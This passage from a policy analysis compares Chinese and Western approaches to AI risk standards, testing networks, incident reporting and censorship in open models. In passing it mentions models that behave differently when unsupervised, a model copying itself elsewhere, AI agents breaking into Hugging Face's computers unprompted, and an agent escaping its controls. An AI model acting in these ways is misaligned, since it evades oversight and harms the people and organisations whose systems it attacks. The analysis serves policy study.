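In April 2024 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) proposed an international text on the subject, with An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. SAC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) argues that existing ISO standards don't cover the specific risks of generative AI or settle which of the companies involved should deal with them. SAC asked for a technical specification, which needs only two thirds of the votes, and aimed to publish it in January 2027. SC 42 was still working on it in December 2025.

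ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an early outline, lists eight objectives. Under one, developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under another, they should avoid models that seek a higher reward by behaving differently when unsupervised. Chinese engineers thus proposed a broader list of severe risks internationally than China's compulsory question bank has to cover.

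The outline does not include the Chinese standard's "core socialist values". The nearest equivalent, under accuracy, is that output should align with "mainstream social values". Any government, including one that censors, could read that as its own values.

| Text | What a tester would measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard for chatbot services (2025) | Share of acceptable answers to questions on 31 risks | Models that deceive their operators, help with biological weapons |
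| ISO/IEC outline on generative AI (2024) | Nothing yet; it names objectives and sources of risk | Risk analysis, controls, tests, pass marks |
| ISO/IEC risk guidance, copied by the EU | The organisation decides | A common set of questions, pass marks |
| Draft European definitions (2025) | Nothing; it defines terms | Everything else |

The outline's headings for risk analysis and controls have no text under them, though later drafts may have filled them in. The existing text is fairly clear that managing malicious users is difficult for a model's developer and is the responsibility of the platforms and services that offer the model to the public. This is sensible up to a point, since a developer can't watch what people do with a model they have downloaded, but it can still test before release whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The arrangement also suits developers of open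 models, such as Alibaba, although Alibaba's cloud business would take on some of the duty.

The text may not apply in China as written, even though China leads the drafting. At the committee's December 2025 meeting, Alibaba Cloud staff who had contributed to the international draft proposed a Chinese standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the draft's framework but thought its technical specifications would probably need substantial changes to work in China. Many of the experts present wanted to publish the Chinese standard first.

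The Chinese-led technical specification on controllability from 2024 deals specifically with loss of control. It covers how an operator observes an automated system, takes over control and checks that the handover works. These procedures are useful for a vehicle or a factory robot, but less useful for a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

### The testing network

Standards take years to write, but the most capable models change every few months, so government institutes that test these models compare their methods directly. On 21 November 2024, several of them met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

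The International Network of AI Safety Institutes builds on a statement that leaders adopted at the Seoul summit without China. CnAISDA, China's network for talks with foreign institutes, launched three months after the international network and hasn't joined it.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes it as one of a series of such changes, and the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name might make the group slightly easier for China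 to work with, since a government can take part in measurement without accepting anyone's list of dangers, though nothing suggests that this was the purpose.

Members agree on several principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that testers should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check how a model behaves in different languages, because its safeguards may be weaker in some. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, for independent testers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make two results comparable, and how much effort to put into finding everything a model can do. That effort can change a result a great deal, because a model that seems harmless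 when asked once may not seem so when given tools and a hundred attempts.

The institutes have also run tests together. Before the launch, Britain, the United States and Singapore ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models. Later rounds covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and then AI agents.

The network has published no account of a joint test with a Chinese government body, though there may have been tests in private or outside the network. Foreign institutes do test Chinese models on their own, as the American centre, CAISI, did with DeepSeek's in 2025. They don't need permission, because anyone can download an open model. But neither side learns from such a test how the other works, and a Chinese company can dismiss a bad result because it came from a rival government.

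### Does China dominate?

The counts don't support the claim that China dominates AI standards. China has led about a tenth of the texts in SC 42, which gives it real influence, but the secretariat is American and other countries have led most of the work. Even the Chinese outline on generative AI borrows foreign language. Its phrase "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" is also the name of a risk category in a 2024 document from NIST, the American government's standards institute.

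China's influence is strongest on data and computing, where Chinese experts lead the working groups, and seems weakest on testing. At the December meeting, Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the Chinese committee, said that China had historically taken its testing and evaluation methods from abroad. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one.

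The claim may still be partly right. China's share may grow, with five more texts on the way. Chinese experts also hold posts elsewhere in ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, such as leading its group on smart cities, as SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports. Without the same figures for the United States, Germany or Japan, it is unclear whether 106 experts is an unusually large delegation or a fairly normal one for a country with so many AI companies.

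China might also find allies for the votes. In September 2025, nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and Iran, promised to coordinate more closely on technical standards for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In the hypothetical vote of 30, eight countries were enough to block a standard. All nine would have to join SC 42 as participating members and vote together, and even then they could block a text more easily than pass one.

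### The same formula, different results

Governments that disagree about values might still agree on how to measure something. A test method specifies how to get a number, and each government can decide which number is acceptable. SC 42's specification on classification, one of the six Chinese-led texts, is a test method.

Suppose testers in Europe and China examine the same filter, which is meant to block a chatbot's harmful answers. They use the same 1,000 answers, and the filter blocks 135 of them. The European reviewers consider 100 of the 1,000 harmful, and the filter caught 90 of those:

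90 / 100 = 90%

The Chinese reviewers agree about those 100, but they also mark 60 answers on political subjects as harmful. The filter happened to block 10 of these, so for them it caught 100 out of 160:

100 / 160 = 62.5%

If both governments require 90%, the filter passes in Europe and fails in China, even though nobody made a mistake and both used the same formula. The results differ because the reviewers' values influenced which answers they judged harmful, and a standard for the calculation can't remove that influence.

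This problem is much smaller for some severe risks. If a model writes a program to break into a computer, engineers in Beijing and London will get the same result when they test whether it works. Chemists in both countries would also mostly agree on whether a set of instructions would produce a nerve agent.

Secrecy is the obstacle for these risks, as it is in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Canada's institute argues that testers should publish as much as they can but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards. The American and Chinese governments could agree on how to build a test, each write their own secret questions, and run them on the same five open models. If both ranked the models in roughly the same order, each would have some reason to trust the other's method. They would learn nothing about closed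 models unless the companies gave them access.

Industrial policy is another obstacle. Yang described a "closed-loop" system in which China supplies its own chips, models and tests. The Chinese committee also wants other countries to adopt its benchmarks, including one for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people in most intellectual work. The United States has its own testing guidance, which the network's document builds on. Each government may be more willing to accept the idea of a common test than the other's version of it.

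They might not have to choose between two finished systems, because the science is still young. After two years of work together, the network's members still list how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, as an open question.

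## What happens if two accounts of AI risk persist?

If China and the West keep ranking AI risks differently, some dangers may fall outside everyone's rules, and warnings about accidents may come late. Governments may use each other as a reason not to slow down, and companies and smaller countries may have to deal with two systems. Some of this is already happening, but the worst outcomes are still forecasts, and some of the problems would exist even if everyone agreed about risk.

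### Risks that no rule covers

Military AI is the largest gap in the rules, but the different accounts of risk didn't create that gap. The great powers seem to agree that they want few rules on military AI. EU lawmakers left it out of the AI Act, the General Assembly left it out of the UN panel's work, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest summit principles on it.

Different priorities explain a gap around open models. A Chinese company has to test a public chatbot for 31 risks, but help with biological weapons isn't one of them. The rules also cover only services for the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that someone downloads in Senegal. The American tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 focus on hacking and are voluntary for developers. EU law covers the most powerful models on the EU market, so a large Chinese developer with European customers has to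 look for severe risks, but one without European customers may not have to.

Companies can also each assume that another is responsible for a risk. The ISO outline on generative AI makes the platforms that offer a model responsible for dealing with malicious users. A Chinese developer could rely on that and skip testing whether its model helps users build weapons, while an American hosting company assumes that the developer ran those tests.

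No publicly known disaster has come from such a gap, and the forecast depends on how capable open models become. The Chinese government may close part of the gap. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. The report links the limits to national security, so the aim may be to keep the technology at home rather than to protect users abroad.

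### Incidents without a common definition

Suppose an American company's AI agents copy patient records from a clinic in Jakarta and damage nothing. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the same theft in Lisbon might count because of the privacy breach. It might not count under the new incident channel between the US and China, which has no published threshold. Indonesia isn't part of that channel, so its government would find out only if the clinic, the company or another government told it.

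The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack another company's computers without being told to, but not that a missing definition makes such an attack worse. No other public case seems to show that either.

The forecast relies on other kinds of accident. In 1986 Soviet officials said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. An AI accident may be harder for a neighbour to detect, because a stolen file or a copied model doesn't trigger alarms in other countries.

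### Each side as the other's excuse

American officials often present speed as a form of safety. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would be won "by building", not by worrying about safety (quoted in Siddiqui et al.). He didn't name China in that line, but Treasury Secretary Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Chinese officials complain instead that American restrictions are unfair and hold back progress. Xi asked other countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". These statements make it awkward for a Chinese regulator to hold back a successful model, since Washington is already trying to slow the same companies, though neither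 statement is an argument for testing Chinese models less.

Whether this pressure can be relieved depends on what each government fears most. In a hypothetical example, governments A and B each decide whether to make their developers wait for safety tests. The numbers are A's ratings of each result.

| A's choice | B's choice | If A mainly fears falling behind | If A mainly fears loss of control |
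|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 3 | 3 |
| Rush | Wait | 4 | 2 |
| Rush | Rush | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | Rush | 0 | 0 |

If A mainly fears falling behind, it does better by rushing, whatever B does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when B has the same preferences. If A mainly fears loss of control, it would rather wait as long as B waits too (3 against 2). Proof that B is waiting would then lead A to wait, but it wouldn't in the first case. Inspectors can therefore help two governments that fear loss of control, but they can't by themselves hold back a government that mainly fears falling behind.

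The American government has restrained a developer at least once. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners, even those inside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access more widely. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Some customers left in the meantime. AI Central's blog post *Tug-of-War* reports that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Chinese models rose from about 11% of American firms' use before February to more than 30%. The suspension can't explain all the increase, because the comparison starts four months before the controls and Chinese models were much cheaper. Still, the episode gave American companies an example to use against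 the next restriction.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion and asked for tighter limits on Chinese models. He argued that the models could give China a military advantage or help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks.

### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company in Wuhan trains a large chatbot and wants to sell it in China and the EU.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before release. The provider also needs a bank of test questions, including political ones. According to the regulator, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

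In the EU, no official has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The company must publish a summary of its training data, have a policy on copyright and tell users that they are dealing with a machine. If the model counts as a systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and meet the extra duties on testing and incidents.

Some of the work, such as keeping records of the training data and labelling AI-generated images, serves both the Chinese and EU markets. The political questions are useful only in China, and the tests for weapons and loss of control are compulsory only in the EU.

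Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, and a chatbot that truthfully tells a user who he was could get the company into trouble in China. The AI Act doesn't require a chatbot to answer the question, so the company could probably sell the same model in Europe, with no answer about Liu, without breaking that law. Some customers, such as a newspaper in Warsaw, might not want to buy it.

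The company could put a filter on its Chinese service or train the refusal into the model itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a filter affects only the provider's own service, while a limit in the model's weights is copied along with the model. The filter is better for European customers, but training the limit into one model for both markets may be simpler for the company.

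A request for evidence could cause more trouble than the chatbot's answers. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether this would cover the European Commission's questions about a model. If it does, a company might have to wait for Chinese approval before answering them.

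Companies can already see both sets of duties, but claims about how much the overlap costs them and whether it keeps smaller firms out of one market are still mostly predictions.

### Countries with two offers

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, on 25 June 2026 and signed the founding agreement of China's WAICO three weeks later. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that Kazakhstan's government hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing. Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, describes similar pragmatism at home, where the national language model comes from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI and teachers use OpenAI's products.

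In August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation. The letter would tell them that they couldn't belong to both Pax Silica and overlapping groups that expect something different from them. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, according to The Indian Express. The department hadn't sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev, and Kazakhstan was still working with both sides.

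Kazakhstan is in a better position to do this than most countries. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators bought, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The United States might be less patient with a country that has nothing it needs.

*WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion piece in Daily Sabah, argues that countries don't have to choose between the two, because Pax Silica deals with materials and WAICO with norms. A country can then buy chips from one side and take training from the other. But Pax Silica's members also want to depend less on rivals' AI models. A Kazakh ministry that ran a Chinese model on American chips would work against that aim, even though the draft letter, as reported, objects only to membership of rival initiatives.

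India deals with both sides less visibly. It belongs to Pax Silica and not to WAICO, but as a BRICS member it could still benefit from China's AI cooperation centres.

China doesn't ask countries to work with it exclusively. Its position paper for a UN meeting in July said that every country may choose its own path in digital technology (Stanciuc 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). This is an easy position for China to take while the United States has the best chips. Critics doubt that countries will remain free to choose. *Does China’s world AI coalition change the global order?*, an Israeli-focused opinion piece published by JNS, calls WAICO a vehicle for Chinese influence in which "the knowledge, technology and rules are all made in China".

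It is too early to speak of two blocs. WAICO had 38 signatories, and AI Central counted 24 members of Pax Silica in August, including the EU itself. Kazakhstan is in both, so together they include about 60 states, and roughly 130 UN members are in neither.

### What spreads with open models

A government can stay out of both groups and still depend on Chinese AI, because its companies and universities may use Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Counting automated downloads, the Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, and the American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for about four fifths of the Chinese total. Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of the adapted versions that developers published in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

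Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated test that downloads the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one. Other evidence is consistent with the download figures, however. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-model use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family.

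These models often restrict their answers on political topics. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and none of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model answered that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was released before the 2023 rules took effect, which suggests that regulation matters, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

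Liu and colleagues used newer models and a stricter comparison. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also responded cautiously to requests for help organising people in support of the government, which suggests that the limits target mobilisation as well as criticism.

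That study found less support for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general. Chinese models were stricter than American ones, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points wider on political requests than on other harmful ones. But randomly assigning the models to the two countries would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two American models.

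Users notice when a model refuses to answer, so refusals may be an easier problem than slanted answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models that can interpret images. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals became rarer, but answers that followed the Chinese government's account became more common. Such an answer might call a detention camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. The four Qwen models differ in size and design, so politics may not be the only reason for the change.

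The limits seldom matter in ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals (0.08%) in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Most of the refusals concerned a Chinese liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Results also depended on which company's servers ran the model, so at least some of the filtering was probably done by the hosting service rather than built into the model's weights.

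The evidence shows that Chinese models have spread and that many of them limit their answers about Chinese politics, but not that foreign users have changed their views or that a Senegalese ministry that uses a Chinese model will start censoring its citizens. Users can also alter open models. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained one of DeepSeek's models to answer questions that the original avoided.

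American models also reflect their makers' choices, and users of closed models can't retrain them as freely as open ones or keep using them if Washington cuts off access, as it did in June. The most important safety weakness of Chinese models may be gaps in testing rather than anything political. If the developer never tested a model for help with biological weapons, everyone who downloads it takes on that risk.

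### The case for several forums

A divided system also has defenders. Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI should have one central organisation. As Guey and colleagues summarise their argument, fragmentation has costs but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. A central body could have more political weight and save governments from duplicating work, but it could also be slow, and if its founders designed it badly, everyone would be stuck with the result.

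Recent experience gives this some support. The testing institutes compared methods for advanced models within months of starting their network, while the UN needed most of a year to agree on the terms of a scientific panel. The tests might never have happened if each had needed approval from 193 governments. But experiments help only if somebody compares the results, and China's institutes aren't in the network.

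A single organisation could also spread one side's political controls. If its members agreed that safe AI must protect "social stability", a government could cite the rule when it made a chatbot conceal a massacre. China, in turn, fears that a body run by Western governments would make their idea of human rights a condition for getting technology. Both fears are plausible, since Chinese engineers have already proposed an international text saying that AI output should match "mainstream social values", and several Western-led groups admit only countries that share their values.

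This is a good argument against a single global rule on what chatbots may say. It is a much weaker one against common rules on engineered diseases, which would spread across borders whatever people in each country think about censorship. Separate rules make sense only where the harm stays mostly in the country that chose them.

### A narrow common core

Several proposals would leave political content to each country and limit international agreement to a few dangers that both sides already name. Governments wouldn't have to give the same reasons for a ban. A Chinese official could ban advice on nerve gas as illegal content, and an American official could ban it as a threat to national security.

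This has some support in China. The statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference backed guardrails for frontier models and clear limits for AI agents, according to Financial Express. It is less clear whether anyone could tell if a government kept its promise.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| People control the use of nuclear weapons | Published doctrine, some military exercises | Software in command systems |
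| Governments warn each other of AI incidents | Whether a warning came before the victim found out | Accidents that stay inside a company |
| AI models don't help make weapons of mass destruction | How a released open model answers | Closed models, altered copies, secret state laboratories |

**Human control of weapons.** Biden and Xi have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this promise is the hardest of these to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but no nuclear power would let a rival read the software that links its radars to its leaders. Even if one did, engineers could change the program after the inspectors left. The promise is still useful because each country has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war. Those reasons are weaker for drones and other conventional weapons, because a faster machine may win the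 battle, so the lack of verification matters more.

Governments can check afterwards whether another country kept a promise to warn them of AI incidents, at least when the harm reaches them. If investigators in Berlin traced an attack to a Chinese company's AI agents, and Beijing had known for a week without warning Germany, it would be fairly clear that China had broken its promise. An incident might stay secret if an agent escaped its controls but never left the company's own network.

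The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks suggest how to write a threshold. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if an event meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. An AI version could use similar criteria without settling whether the cause was a bad model, a criminal or a careless company. A clear definition wouldn't guarantee honest reporting, though, because governments have been slow to report outbreaks despite the rule.

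A rule that AI models must not help with weapons is the best candidate for verification, but only for open models. Specialists in any country can test an open model without permission once its developer releases it. They can't inspect a closed model in the same way unless its developer cooperates, and they can't test every copy of an open model that someone has retrained to remove its safeguards.

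A promise about commercial models would also not cover governments' own weapons programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after ratifying it. A ban on AI help with weapons would therefore do more against terrorists than against states. To keep that help from terrorists, the most useful time to test an open model is before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Neither China nor the United States has offered to let the other's testers examine its models before release.
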